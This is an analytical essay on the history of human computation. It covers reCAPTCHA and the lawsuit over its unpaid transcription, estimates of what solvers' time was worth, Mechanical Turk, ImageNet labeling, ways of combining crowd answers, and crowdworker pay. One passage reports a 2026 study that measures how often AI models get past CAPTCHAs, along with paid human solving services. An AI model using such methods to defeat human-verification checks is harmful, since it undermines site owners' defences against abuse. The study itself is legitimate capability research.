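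Several people who commented on the announcement asked why Google showed a puzzle at all if it already knew that a visitor was human. One suspected that the real purpose was to get people to decipher house numbers. The announcement didn't mention this use, and the only reason it gave for using numbers was that people found them easy. Another commenter complained of being mistaken for a program and needing 10 to 15 attempts to pass. A third advertised a service that paid people to type CAPTCHAs. Such a service defeats any CAPTCHA, however hard, because a real person solves it.

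In December 2014 Google replaced the text box with a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, wrote that distorted text was "no longer a dependable test" by itself, citing the 99.8 percent result, which he had helped to produce. Most visitors to sites that used the new version could pass with a click. The rest might have to select all the cats or all the turkeys, for example, from a grid of pictures. Shet called this a "classic Computer Vision problem of image labeling". Von Ahn and colleagues had suggested at the end of their 2008 paper that a method like theirs might label large quantities of images. Shet did not say whether Google would keep the answers as labels, which was later disputed.

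The checkbox reduced the work people did. In one week, more than 60 percent of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80 percent of traffic at Humble Bundle, a game store, got through without a puzzle. By March 2017, most visitors no longer even had to tick the box, according to The Next Web's *Google's security AI is now so smart it doesn't need to ask* (2017).

The following year, *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) announced a version with no puzzle. It watches how visitors behave on a website, preferably across several pages, and gives the site's owner a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for how suspicious they seem. The owner can then let them through, ask for another check such as a code sent to their phone, or combine the score with other information. Liu also suggested using the score to help train the site's own fraud-detection model. Visitors to these sites no longer transcribe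 or label anything, but their behavior can still become data for a learning system, and they are less likely to notice because they have no task to do.

### A test that runs out of tasks

By 2026, some of Google's checks did not depend on a mental task. In the May article *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, Holwerda (2026) criticized a rule requiring people who verify themselves on an Android phone to have a recent version of Google's background software. This requirement checks the phone, and it shuts out people who have removed Google's software from theirs.

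Google was also testing a check in which visitors make gestures, such as a wave, in front of a camera. Its software locates 21 points on the hand. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, Google deletes the video afterwards and doesn't use the data for anything else. If so, the check produces no transcriptions or labels. It also may not be secure, because James (2026), in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*, reported that testers got past it with a stock photo. Visual and audio puzzles remained available for people who could not make the gestures.

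Those puzzles were becoming less reliable as well. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, which they had to solve by operating a web page. Four of the models read distorted text correctly every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, solving 90 percent of the puzzles, but only 56 percent of those that required clicking icons in a particular order. The paper also tested stricter versions of eight of the puzzle types, which also checked how the models reached their answers, for instance whether they dragged a slider in a plausible way. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 percent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 45 percent.

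Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in imitating how a person uses a page. The researchers had designed these checks themselves, so the results may not apply to those companies use, and stronger models have appeared since. The evidence was mixed as of September, according to *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic had described a powerful Claude model getting stuck on a simple image puzzle, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had, according to unofficial reports, beaten all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs.

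An original CAPTCHA needs a task that people find easy and machines cannot do. reCAPTCHA also required answers that somebody wanted, which gives developers a reason to automate the task. Distorted text met both requirements for several years, and street numbers met them for less time. Newer checks look for signs of a person in how someone moves a mouse, what phone they own or whether they have a hand. These checks may still keep out some programs, but they don't ask anyone to read a word or name an object, so they produce no answers that a library or mapmaker could use.

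## Did people solving reCAPTCHAs agree to the work, and what was it worth?

Von Ahn's group openly said that reCAPTCHA transcribed books. They reported that websites that switched to it typically got fewer complaints, partly because some users were happier to type words for a good cause. Their evidence was a blog search on one day in July 2008, which found a great many posts praising the project. But people who blog about a CAPTCHA are unusual, and most people encountered reCAPTCHA as an obstacle while trying to do something else.

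After Google bought reCAPTCHA, it continued to publicize how people's answers were used. Its promotional page, *Easy on humans*, carried slogans such as "Stop a bot. Save a book." and explained that the answers helped to digitize text and improve maps. The page was aimed mainly at website owners, who decided whether to install reCAPTCHA. The people who had to solve the puzzles could find the page but had no particular reason to look for it.

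A prompt that later appeared in a court case told users only that the puzzle was "necessary to prevent automated signups". This was true of the control word, but the prompt did not mention that the other word came from a text Google wanted to transcribe.

The purpose also changed after people had heard about the books. When house numbers began to appear in 2012, Google said in a statement quoted by the software company WingArc that they were an experiment that might help it fight bots. It added that it often took data from Street View to improve its maps. A reader who learned about this from CogDogBlog's *recaptcha all the books* (2013) was bothered because helping to preserve books had given them a "little altruistic boost", and finding addresses for Google did not.

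### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who lived in Massachusetts, had to type two words when she signed up for Gmail in August 2014. She sued Google in January 2015, hoping to represent other users too. She argued in her complaint that typing the second word was free labor, which Google had obtained by not telling users what it was for. Google profited by transcribing texts for paying customers such as the New York Times, and by showing advertisements to people who used Google Books and Google Maps.

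Gmail's terms of service, which the plaintiff had accepted when she signed up, required the case to be heard in California under California law. A federal magistrate judge, Corley (2016), dismissed it in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*.

The main problem was that the omission was not "material". Under the California consumer law at issue, a company that alone knows a fact may have to disclose it, but only if a reasonable consumer would consider it important in deciding what to do. Rojas-Lozano had not alleged that she would have refused the puzzle if she had known about the transcription, and her lawyer told the court he had never asked her. Corley thought she obviously would not have refused, because nobody would give up a free email account to avoid typing one word.

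Rojas-Lozano also had to show that she had lost something. "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage," Corley wrote. In an earlier case, a court had let Facebook users sue over advertisements that used their names and photographs, but California law recognizes the commercial value of a person's endorsement, and Corley knew of no law that put a value on the few seconds it takes to type a word. Rojas-Lozano could not rely on laws on unpaid wages because she was not Google's employee. Corley also sided with Google on whether the practice was unfair, after weighing those seconds against the free account and the improvements to Google's other free services.

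Law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, that parties to an exchange rarely gain equally and that a plaintiff needs to show more than the other side's larger gain.

That seems right as far as it goes, but in her argument about materiality, Corley assumed that the alternative to typing both words was to go without Gmail, when only the control word had to be right. Another reader of CogDogBlog had worked this out and was typing wrong answers for the pictures. Someone who knew this and could tell which item was the control could therefore refuse the transcription and still have the account. Rojas-Lozano does not seem to have made this argument.

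The legal test also differs from the test of consent used here. When people would lose a lot by refusing, knowing more is unlikely to change what they do. This makes an omission less likely to be material, but it also makes consent weaker. Someone who refused to solve Google's puzzle did not get an email account, while a player who quit the ESP Game lost only points.

Corley dismissed the case at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim. The ruling therefore does not establish what most users saw or believed, how much Google earned from their answers, or whether the company's publicity was enough to inform them. Corley accepted the allegation that the second word had no security purpose, which was probably too strong, because transcribed words could become new control words in the 2008 design.

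Corley refused to let Rojas-Lozano amend the complaint again because she thought no additional facts could save it. The decision is therefore good evidence that these claims were weak under California law. But it is not evidence that users had agreed to transcribe books, and it did not cover image puzzles.

### The 819-million-hour estimate

A few seconds may be trivial for one person, but reCAPTCHA took them from a very large number of people. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, tried to add them up. They estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth at least $6.1 billion in "free wages". The calculation has two parts:

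| | Text puzzles (5 years) | Checkbox and image puzzles (9 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles a day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Total puzzles | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Average time | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds |
| Total time | 497 million hours | 322 million hours |
| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

The multiplication is correct. The federal minimum wage was $7.25, not $7.50, but using the correct figure only lowers the total to $5.9 billion.

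The number of puzzles is a much bigger problem. Searles and colleagues took the figure of 100 million a day from a 2010 FAQ page about reCAPTCHA and applied it to all 14 years. They treat it as the number of puzzles in their calculation but as the number of "distinct daily users" in their introduction. They consider the figure conservative because reCAPTCHA probably grew after 2010.

The daily number of puzzles may well have grown, and it was certainly not constant. The mid-2008 output of 4 million words a day took only about 11 million puzzles. From 2017, many visitors got through without ticking a box, so a growing number of checks may have taken them no time. The estimate of total hours is proportional to the average daily count, so an average of 50 million would give 410 million hours and an average of 200 million would give 1.6 billion. The paper gives no evidence that would narrow this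 range.

The times per puzzle are better supported. Searles and colleagues added reCAPTCHA to a real sign-up and password-recovery page at the University of California, Irvine, and timed more than 9,000 attempts by about 3,600 people over 13 months. The checkbox took an average of 1.85 seconds and the image puzzles 10.4 seconds. Most of these people were students, who are probably faster than the public. In an earlier study, Mechanical Turk workers took 14 to 26 seconds on the image puzzles. The 9.8 seconds for text is also lower than the 13.06 seconds von Ahn and colleagues measured. So if the daily count were right, the total would probably be too low.

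The paper's larger figures are much less credible. It values the tracking cookies that reCAPTCHA created at $888 billion by multiplying 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the average value of a cookie over its lifetime. This counts a new cookie every time the same person solves another puzzle. *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith*, a critique on the technology blog Pixel Envy, points out that the total is nearly half of Google's revenue since it bought reCAPTCHA. News sites repeated the $888 billion figure anyway, along with the 819 million hours.

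### How much of that time was extra?

Even if people did spend 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, they were not necessarily working for Google during that time. Websites wanted to keep out bots, and most would presumably have used another test without reCAPTCHA. In the 2008 tests, a reCAPTCHA took no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA (13.06 against 13.51 seconds), so by that comparison the transcription added almost no time, at least for people in English-speaking countries.

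Rojas-Lozano instead compared typing two words with typing one, and objected to the second as unnecessary. Her complaint is reasonable, because the control word alone was already ten times stricter against random guessing than the usual standard for a CAPTCHA. If typing one word takes about half as long as typing two, dropping the second would have saved up to half of the 497 million hours in the table, again assuming the daily count is right.

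So how much of people's time reCAPTCHA took depends on what Google would have shown them otherwise. Compared with seven random letters, it took almost no extra time, but compared with a single word, it took several extra seconds from each person. Searles and colleagues multiplied all the time people spent by a wage, which fits neither case. That calculation would make sense only if the puzzles provided no security, which they believe is true of the checkbox and image versions.

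### What solvers were paid

Some people did earn money by solving CAPTCHAs, mostly for spammers. To study this market for *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight services and signed up as workers on two websites that supplied them.

In one example, a program that creates Gmail accounts in bulk encounters a CAPTCHA. It sends the picture to DeCaptcher, a service that charges $2 per thousand answers. A partner site, PixProfit, shows the picture to a worker and pays them $1 per thousand. The worker types the answer, and the program uses it to finish creating the account. DeCaptcher usually took about 17 seconds to reply.

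Other services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and workers typically received between 50 cents and $1. In 2007, workers could earn up to $10 per thousand. Pay fell as the services moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. To find out where the workers were, Motoyama and colleagues sent the services pictures with instructions to enter the current time. Of the answers with a recognizable time, 78 percent matched the time zone that includes China.

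At 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle, these rates come to between 14 and 36 cents an hour, assuming a worker never has to wait for the next puzzle. One site published the earnings of its top 100 workers. They averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses.

Software was not yet a serious alternative to paid human solvers. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 percent of puzzles would have to attempt more than 65 million before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand. Google could change the puzzles long before then.

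More than a third of the puzzles that PixProfit sent to the researchers' accounts were reCAPTCHAs. Workers who typed both words would have been transcribing texts for Google while a spammer paid them. They probably had even less reason than Gmail users to know about the transcription.

The market price was far below the value that Searles and colleagues put on people's time. At the $7.50 an hour they used, solving a text puzzle is worth about 2 cents, or $20 per thousand. At PixProfit's rate of $1 per thousand, all 183 billion text puzzles would have cost $183 million instead of $3.7 billion. But PixProfit's rate mainly reflects how little people in poor countries would accept for the work. The spammers also wanted email accounts and had no use for the words, so the rate isn't a price for transcription.

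The cost of hiring typists is a better guide to what the transcription was worth. In mid-2008, professionals would have needed about 2,200 hours to type each day's suspicious words twice. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25, that is about $16,000 a day, or $1.50 per thousand puzzles. The people solving the puzzles spent about 39,000 hours a day on them, nearly 18 times as long, which would have cost $284,000 a day at the same wage. Most of that time went into proving that they were human, or into repeated readings of words that a typist could have read more quickly in context.

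This leaves out any value the answers had as training data, which could be greater than the value of the text. That training value is the main point of dispute over the image puzzles, but there is little public evidence about it for the text puzzles.

### Did the image grids produce labels?

Searles and colleagues concluded that the "true purpose" of the newer reCAPTCHA was to collect free image labels and tracking cookies. They argued that researchers had already beaten image CAPTCHAs in 2010, so it made no sense for Google to introduce one for security in 2014. They estimated that reCAPTCHA had produced 250 billion labels, worth between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion each time Google sold them.

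This argument about motive is not very convincing. A test that software can sometimes pass still makes abuse more expensive, and Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs should be judged by that effect. According to Pixel Envy, the security company Trend Micro found in 2023 that popular solving services were still sending puzzles to people. Security is therefore a believable reason for using the grids, though there could also be a second one.

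The paper's evidence that Google sold the labels is a price list for Google's Data Labeling Service. The list shows what Google charged for labeling, but not that any of the labels came from reCAPTCHA. The estimate of 250 billion also counts every text and image puzzle as a new label that someone would buy, although reCAPTCHA needed several people's answers to transcribe a single word.

Google's own promotional page is much stronger evidence. Google wrote there that solving its puzzles helped to "annotate images, and build machine learning datasets". Under the slogan "Stop a bot. Build a bot.", it said that images labeled by people went into datasets that could be used to train machine-learning systems. The page dates from the launch of invisible reCAPTCHA, when image grids had been in use for some time. Google did not say there which images it used, how many labels it kept or which products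 they improved.

Google later took a different position. In a 2021 post quoted by Pixel Envy, it called reCAPTCHA Enterprise "a pure security product" and said it did not use the information for any other purpose. In 2024, responding to the claims by Searles and colleagues, it told The Register the puzzle images were already labeled.

The earlier and later statements can both be true if Google stopped collecting labels at some point. The 2021 post began with the word "Today", which would fit, but Google does not seem to have announced such a change. An image could also have a label before anyone sees it, and people's answers could still be useful for checking that label. Google would need to know some of the answers anyway to tell who had passed.

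Some image puzzles probably did help to produce or check training labels, because Google advertised this itself. How many did so, and until when, is unknown. Outsiders cannot tell from the puzzles, since a picture of a bus looks the same whether or not Google keeps the answer.

Google's current terms are more restrictive. In January 2026, *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced that from April 2 Google would process reCAPTCHA data only on behalf of the websites that use it. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Google may use the data only to provide and maintain the service and keep its security effective. Google could apparently still use the answers to detect bots, but not to label images for an unrelated product.

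The change also removed the links to Google's privacy policy and terms from the reCAPTCHA badge. Website owners are now responsible for telling visitors what happens to their data. Several owners who replied to the announcement doubted they had gained much control, and one asked how customers could give Google instructions under a contract that Google had written.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo, the self-driving car company that has the same parent as Google, has declined to confirm that people solving reCAPTCHAs have been training self-driving cars. Many people believe they have, because the grids so often show traffic lights, buses and crosswalks. The journalist Mark Healy began an article by declaring this "confirmed", then called Waymo, which said only that it used many different methods of labeling.

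The engineers Healy interviewed were also guessing. Michael Cutter, who worked on computer vision at an agricultural technology company, could not imagine Google wasting such valuable data and suspected it used the answers to double-check its software. Another engineer thought Google's algorithms had made human confirmation largely unnecessary.

A simpler explanation for the traffic lights is that Google already had an enormous collection of street photographs, which are full of traffic lights, and had used it for earlier puzzles. Google's promotional page mentioned maps, books and artificial intelligence research, but not cars. Waymo could have used labels from reCAPTCHA, but none of this shows that it did.

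## What did Mechanical Turk change by paying for small judgments?

The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA could only collect judgments that fit into a game or a security check. Amazon Mechanical Turk removed that limit by paying people. From November 2005 until Amazon closed the platform in September 2026, a person or company, called a *requester*, could post almost any small job online and set a price for it.

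### The chess machine

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed Empress Maria Theresa a wooden figure, known as the Turk, that seemed to play chess by itself. A chess master hidden in the cabinet moved the pieces with levers and magnets. The machine toured Europe and the United States, beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin, and burned in 1854. Many spectators suspected a trick, but nobody published a full explanation until 1857.

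Amazon chose the name because its service worked in a similar way. Two Amazon employees, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, wrote in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, that the service presented "a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract, the human processing power" inside. In programming, to "abstract" one part of a system, in this case a person, is to let other parts use it without the programmer having to deal with how it works.

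In its launch notice for Mechanical Turk, Amazon (2005) proposed reversing the usual arrangement, in which people give tasks to computers, by letting programs give tasks to people. It called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". For example, a program could send a photograph with a question about it and receive an answer. The programmer wrote much the same code as they would have written to use image-recognition software, if any had been good enough.

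Amazon itself had needed a service like Mechanical Turk. Thousands of merchants were entering conflicting information into its catalog, and its book-scanning software could not tell whether Japanese text ran vertically or horizontally. Amazon might have millions of these questions one day and few the next, so hiring staff to answer them was impractical. Mechanical Turk let Amazon, and then other companies, call on people for this work without employing them.

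### From posting to payment

Suppose a requester wants to know which of 10,000 photographs show a dog. The requester designs a form that displays one photograph and the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" Each photograph becomes a separate task, which Amazon called a "human intelligence task", or HIT. The requester must also choose the settings described in Amazon's *HIT attributes*, including a title and description for workers to read, the payment, a time limit, and how many different workers may answer.

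The payment could be as low as one cent per answer. If five workers answer each of 10,000 questions at that price, the 50,000 answers cost $500. In 2006 Amazon added a 10 percent fee, or $50 in this example, and required the full amount in advance so that requesters could not take the work without paying.

Requesters could also restrict who saw a task. They might require workers to live in a certain country, pass an automatically graded French test, or have a high enough approval rate on earlier tasks.

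A worker who found the dog question on the website could accept it, click "yes" or "no" and submit the answer. The requester then approved or rejected the answer, and the worker received the cent only if it was approved. Amazon took no part in this decision. If the requester did not decide within 30 days, the system approved the answer automatically. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could shut them out of later tasks. Amazon kept similar statistics on requesters, but in 2006 it did not let workers see them.

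Workers on Mechanical Turk knew that they were working and what each task paid, but not necessarily what the task was for. The settings had no separate field for a task's purpose or the final customer's name. Advice in ACM Queue was to make tasks "self-contained" and "context-free" so that workers could answer quickly without that information.

### Expensify's receipts

Expensify's software fills in an expense report from a photograph of a receipt, a process the company advertised as automated. In November 2017, Rochelle LaPlante, a Mechanical Turk worker, found Expensify customers' receipts among the available tasks. According to Quartz, they included an Uber receipt with the passenger's name and addresses, and a hotel bill from Riyadh with the guest's name and bank account number. The task was to enter the amount the customer had paid.

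Expensify's software read the receipts it could and sent the others to people. The company used Mechanical Turk for this when it started in 2009, then switched to its own transcribers a few years later. Business Insider's *Expensify CEO says its 'automated' service is 'proud' to use humans* (2017) reported that the company tested the platform again from November 15 to 23. The company said the receipts were open to every worker on the platform for only 24 hours of the test.

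David Barrett, Expensify's chief executive, wrote that the test involved less than 0.00004 percent of users. The company had 4.5 million users, so that would be at most one person. Expensify told Business Insider that the test involved about 1 in 25,000 customers, or roughly 180 people if the figure applies to all users. As a fraction, 1 in 25,000 is 0.00004, so Barrett probably added the percent sign by mistake.

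Barrett said that Expensify had never meant to hide its use of people. He said "automated" meant that customers did not have to type in the information themselves, and how this happened was "a technical detail". That is reasonable from a programmer's point of view, but before photographing a medical bill, customers might want to know that a person could read it. LaPlante could read customers' names and addresses, and they had no sign that she existed until she wrote about it on Twitter.

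The Outline quoted LaPlante as saying that several receipt apps besides Expensify used Mechanical Turk. It also cited a 2015 report that workers on CrowdFlower, another crowd platform, were paid one cent per ten recordings to check transcripts of voice commands to Samsung phones.

### Could cheap labels replace expert ones?

Language researchers had usually hired trained people to label their data, which was slow and expensive. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could do the job instead. It used five tasks that already had reference answers, mostly from experts, and collected ten workers' answers to each item.

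| Task | Labels | Cost | Result with ten workers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in 100 headlines | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.69 correlation with experts |
| Rate how similar 30 pairs of words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.95 correlation with earlier ratings |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct |
| Decide which of two events happened first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct |
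| Choose the right meaning of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct |

The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total, or about an eighth of a cent each. The word-similarity task paid two cents for 30 ratings, so a worker who spent three seconds on each rating would have earned 80 cents an hour.

The headline task allowed the most direct comparison with experts, because six of them had rated the same headlines. A single expert's ratings correlated on average at 0.60 with those of the other experts, and a single worker's at 0.43. Averaging four workers' ratings raised this to 0.61. This is the basis for the paper's best-known result, that about four non-experts are as good as one expert, but the figure is an average over seven kinds of rating. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, while even ten fell slightly short on fear.

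The workers also found a mistake in the reference labels for "president". They disagreed with those labels on only one sentence, about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, where "president" had been wrongly labeled as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label.

Snow and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict the emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, it did better when trained on one set of workers' labels than on one expert's. They suggested that individual workers' biases partly canceled out because several workers had contributed to each set. But the program predicted poorly in both cases, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12, so this is weak evidence that workers' labels are better for training.

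The study shows that non-experts can do some labeling very cheaply. It doesn't show this for work that needs training, because the researchers picked tasks they expected untrained people to manage. They also simplified one task, reducing 14 possible relations between events to "before" and "after". One of the researchers worked at Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing start-up that supported the study, although the group published its data for others to check.

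### How workers sorted the pictures in ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) used Mechanical Turk on a much larger scale. Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures each for most of the 80,000 noun meanings in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. ESP Game players tended to choose general words, and a label such as "bank" could mean a river bank or a financial one. Deng and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing the meaning first and then asking people whether a picture matched it.

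The ImageNet team looked for pictures of each category by entering its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and four other languages. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten was right. Each Mechanical Turk task showed a worker a set of candidates, the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia. The worker marked the pictures that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

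The number of votes a picture needed depended on the category, because people agree more easily about cats than about Burmese cats. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a small first sample. From these votes, the researchers estimated how likely a picture was to be right after any combination of "yes" and "no" answers:

| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
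| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

They collected votes on each remaining picture in the category until this estimate reached a chosen threshold. At a 95 percent threshold, two "yes" votes would be enough for a cat, but three would be too few for a Burmese cat.

By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. Workers had chosen them from over 50 million candidates, rejecting about 15 pictures for every one they accepted. A separate group checked 80 of the categories and judged 99.7 percent of their pictures correct.

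That is impressive, but the checkers may have shared the workers' mistakes. The estimates in the table seem to come from the workers' own votes. If so, they measure how well a few votes predict the opinion of a larger group. As in the ESP Game, more votes would not correct an error that most people make, such as mistaking another brown cat for a Burmese. Workers also considered one category at a time, so a photograph of a cat on a sofa could enter the collection under either "cat" or "sofa".

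By April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had worked on ImageNet. The researchers described this work openly in their paper, unlike Expensify in its advertising. In 2012, a deep neural network won ImageNet's annual recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to deep learning.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Paying people also gave them a reason to answer carelessly. An ESP Game player who typed nonsense usually scored nothing, but a Mechanical Turk worker who clicked at random earned money for every answer the requester approved. Few requesters could read thousands of answers themselves, so they needed other ways to find the careless ones.

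Some requesters mixed in check questions whose answers they already knew, as reCAPTCHA did with its control words. These questions measure a worker's accuracy directly, but somebody has to supply the correct answers first, and the requester pays workers to repeat them.

Requesters could also give the same question to several workers and accept the majority's answer. Suppose that three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

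0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three workers label an item independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time, at three times the price. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, in *Get Another Label?*, studied when repeated labels improve the data enough to justify their cost. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) suggested, as a rule of thumb, spending the money on labeling new items once if workers are right at least 85 percent of the time, and paying several people to label each item if they are right only 60 to 70 percent of the time.

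The gain is smaller when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose that three quarters of the pictures in the dog task are easy, and each worker gets 95 percent of those right. The rest are hard, perhaps because they show wolves, and each worker gets only 35 percent of those right. Every worker is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but the majority does much worse than before:

| Workers per picture | Independent mistakes | Mistakes concentrated on hard pictures |
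|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Very many | almost 100% | about 75% |

With three workers, the gain falls from 9.6 percentage points to 1.5. Adding more workers then makes the result worse, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong about the wolves. Disagreement between workers doesn't reliably reveal these errors either, since all three would give the same wrong answer for about 27 percent of the hard pictures.

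### Giving better workers more weight

A simple majority vote also counts careful and careless workers equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had developed an alternative for medical records, where observers can make mistakes about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to Mechanical Turk, it works like this:

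1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as correct for now.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these to estimate how often the worker is wrong.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate workers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, a worker who is right with probability a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 65 percent of the time gets 0.62, and one who guesses at random gets zero. The 95 percent worker outvotes two 65 percent workers, whose weights add up to 1.24. If these three people answer independently, the weighted vote is right 95 percent of the time and a simple majority about 85 percent.

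Snow and colleagues tried a related method that estimated workers' accuracy from a small set of expert labels. It beat a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points in judging the order of events.

The basic Dawid and Skene method assumes that each item has one true answer and that, given that answer, workers make mistakes independently. If most workers label the wolves as dogs, the method may therefore penalize the one person who labeled them correctly, as Stork's patented system could. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extended the model to allow for some items being harder or easier to guess than others.

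A single accuracy score can also mislead. Ipeirotis had workers sort websites by whether they were suitable for a general audience, so that advertisers could avoid pornography. The workers handled 2,500 sites an hour for $12, while a student intern handled 200 for $15. But one worker labeled almost everything "general audience", including 99 percent of the pornographic sites. If 85 percent of sites are suitable, a worker who always answers "general audience" is wrong only 15 percent of the time. A conscientious worker who gets 80 percent of each kind right is wrong 20 percent of the time, yet only that worker's answers help to tell the sites apart. Dawid and Skene's full method addresses this problem by estimating separate error rates for each true category.

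Showing workers their scores caused trouble. Some were furious, and one with 92 percent wanted to know how to reach 100. At a conference, a scientist who trained mice told Ipeirotis, "Your bad workers behave like my mice!" and suggested frustrating the workers. Ipeirotis then had the system respond to bad answers with delays and messages such as "Loading image, please wait…". The delays were partly random so that workers would not recognize them as a penalty. Of the careless workers, many soon left and 15 percent began to submit good work. A worker the system had misjudged would have seen only a slow website, not a decision they could dispute.

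## What did Mechanical Turk workers earn, and what say did they have?

Mechanical Turk listed a price for each task but not the hourly pay, which also depended on how long workers spent finding tasks and how often requesters rejected their answers. Suppose a task pays 5 cents and takes 40 seconds. A worker who does one straight after another finishes 90 an hour and earns $4.50. If finding each task takes another 20 seconds, the worker finishes only 60 and earns $3.00. If requesters also reject one answer in ten, the worker earns $2.70.

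Researchers have estimated typical pay at anywhere from less than $2 an hour to more than $10. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things and asked different people.

### Three attempts to measure pay

The lowest figures come from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which used data from a browser extension that showed workers the hourly rate of tasks. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the extension recorded when 2,676 volunteers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks. The median worker made $1.77 an hour, and only 4 percent made more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

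Even with a log, it was hard to tell how long people had worked. Workers often accepted several tasks at once, so that nobody else could take them, and then did them one by one. Timing each task separately therefore counts some minutes more than once. When Hara and colleagues merged the overlapping tasks, the median hourly wage rose to $2.11. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work time, it fell to $1.99. The median was about $2 an hour under each method.

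Their breakdown of unpaid time is less reliable. They concluded that workers lost the most time on tasks they accepted and then gave up, which took 45,778 hours, nearly a third of the 143,981-hour total. But that total double counts about 45,500 hours when tasks overlapped, and merging the overlaps reduces it to 98,427. Workers therefore probably spent some of the "lost" time doing other tasks. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean was more than six minutes, which suggests that people forgot about some of them. Searching probably took longer than the 4,603 hours in the log, because the method ignored any gap of more than a minute.

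In 2017, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk and four other crowd platforms. According to Gizmodo, they averaged $4.43 an hour for paid time, or $3.31 when unpaid work such as searching for tasks was included. The difference is consistent with the roughly 20 minutes of unpaid work per paid hour that VoxEU reported from the same survey. For Mechanical Turk alone, *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, 2018) gives median hourly earnings, including unpaid time, of $5.63 in the United States and $1.67 in India. After adjustment for the cost of living, the two medians were almost equal.

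Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, were more favorable to the platform. They thought earlier surveys had reached too many heavy users, because Mechanical Turk gives tasks, including surveys, to whoever takes them first. So they drew random samples of American workers at four levels of experience, and 4,094 people answered two surveys in December 2019 and March 2020. They also calculated hourly rates from 26 million completed tasks in the records of CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. All of the paper's authors worked for CloudResearch, which they disclosed. They also published their data and survey questions.

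| Source | Whose pay, and when | Was unpaid time included? | Hourly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues, log | Volunteers who installed an extension, 2014–17 | Abandoned tasks, and short gaps in one version | Median $1.77 to $2.11 per worker |
| Berg, survey | American and Indian workers, 2017 | Yes, as workers reported it | Median $5.63 (US), $1.67 (India) |
| Moss and colleagues, survey | 2,026 American workers, 2019 | The question did not say | Median $6.48, mean $10.41 |
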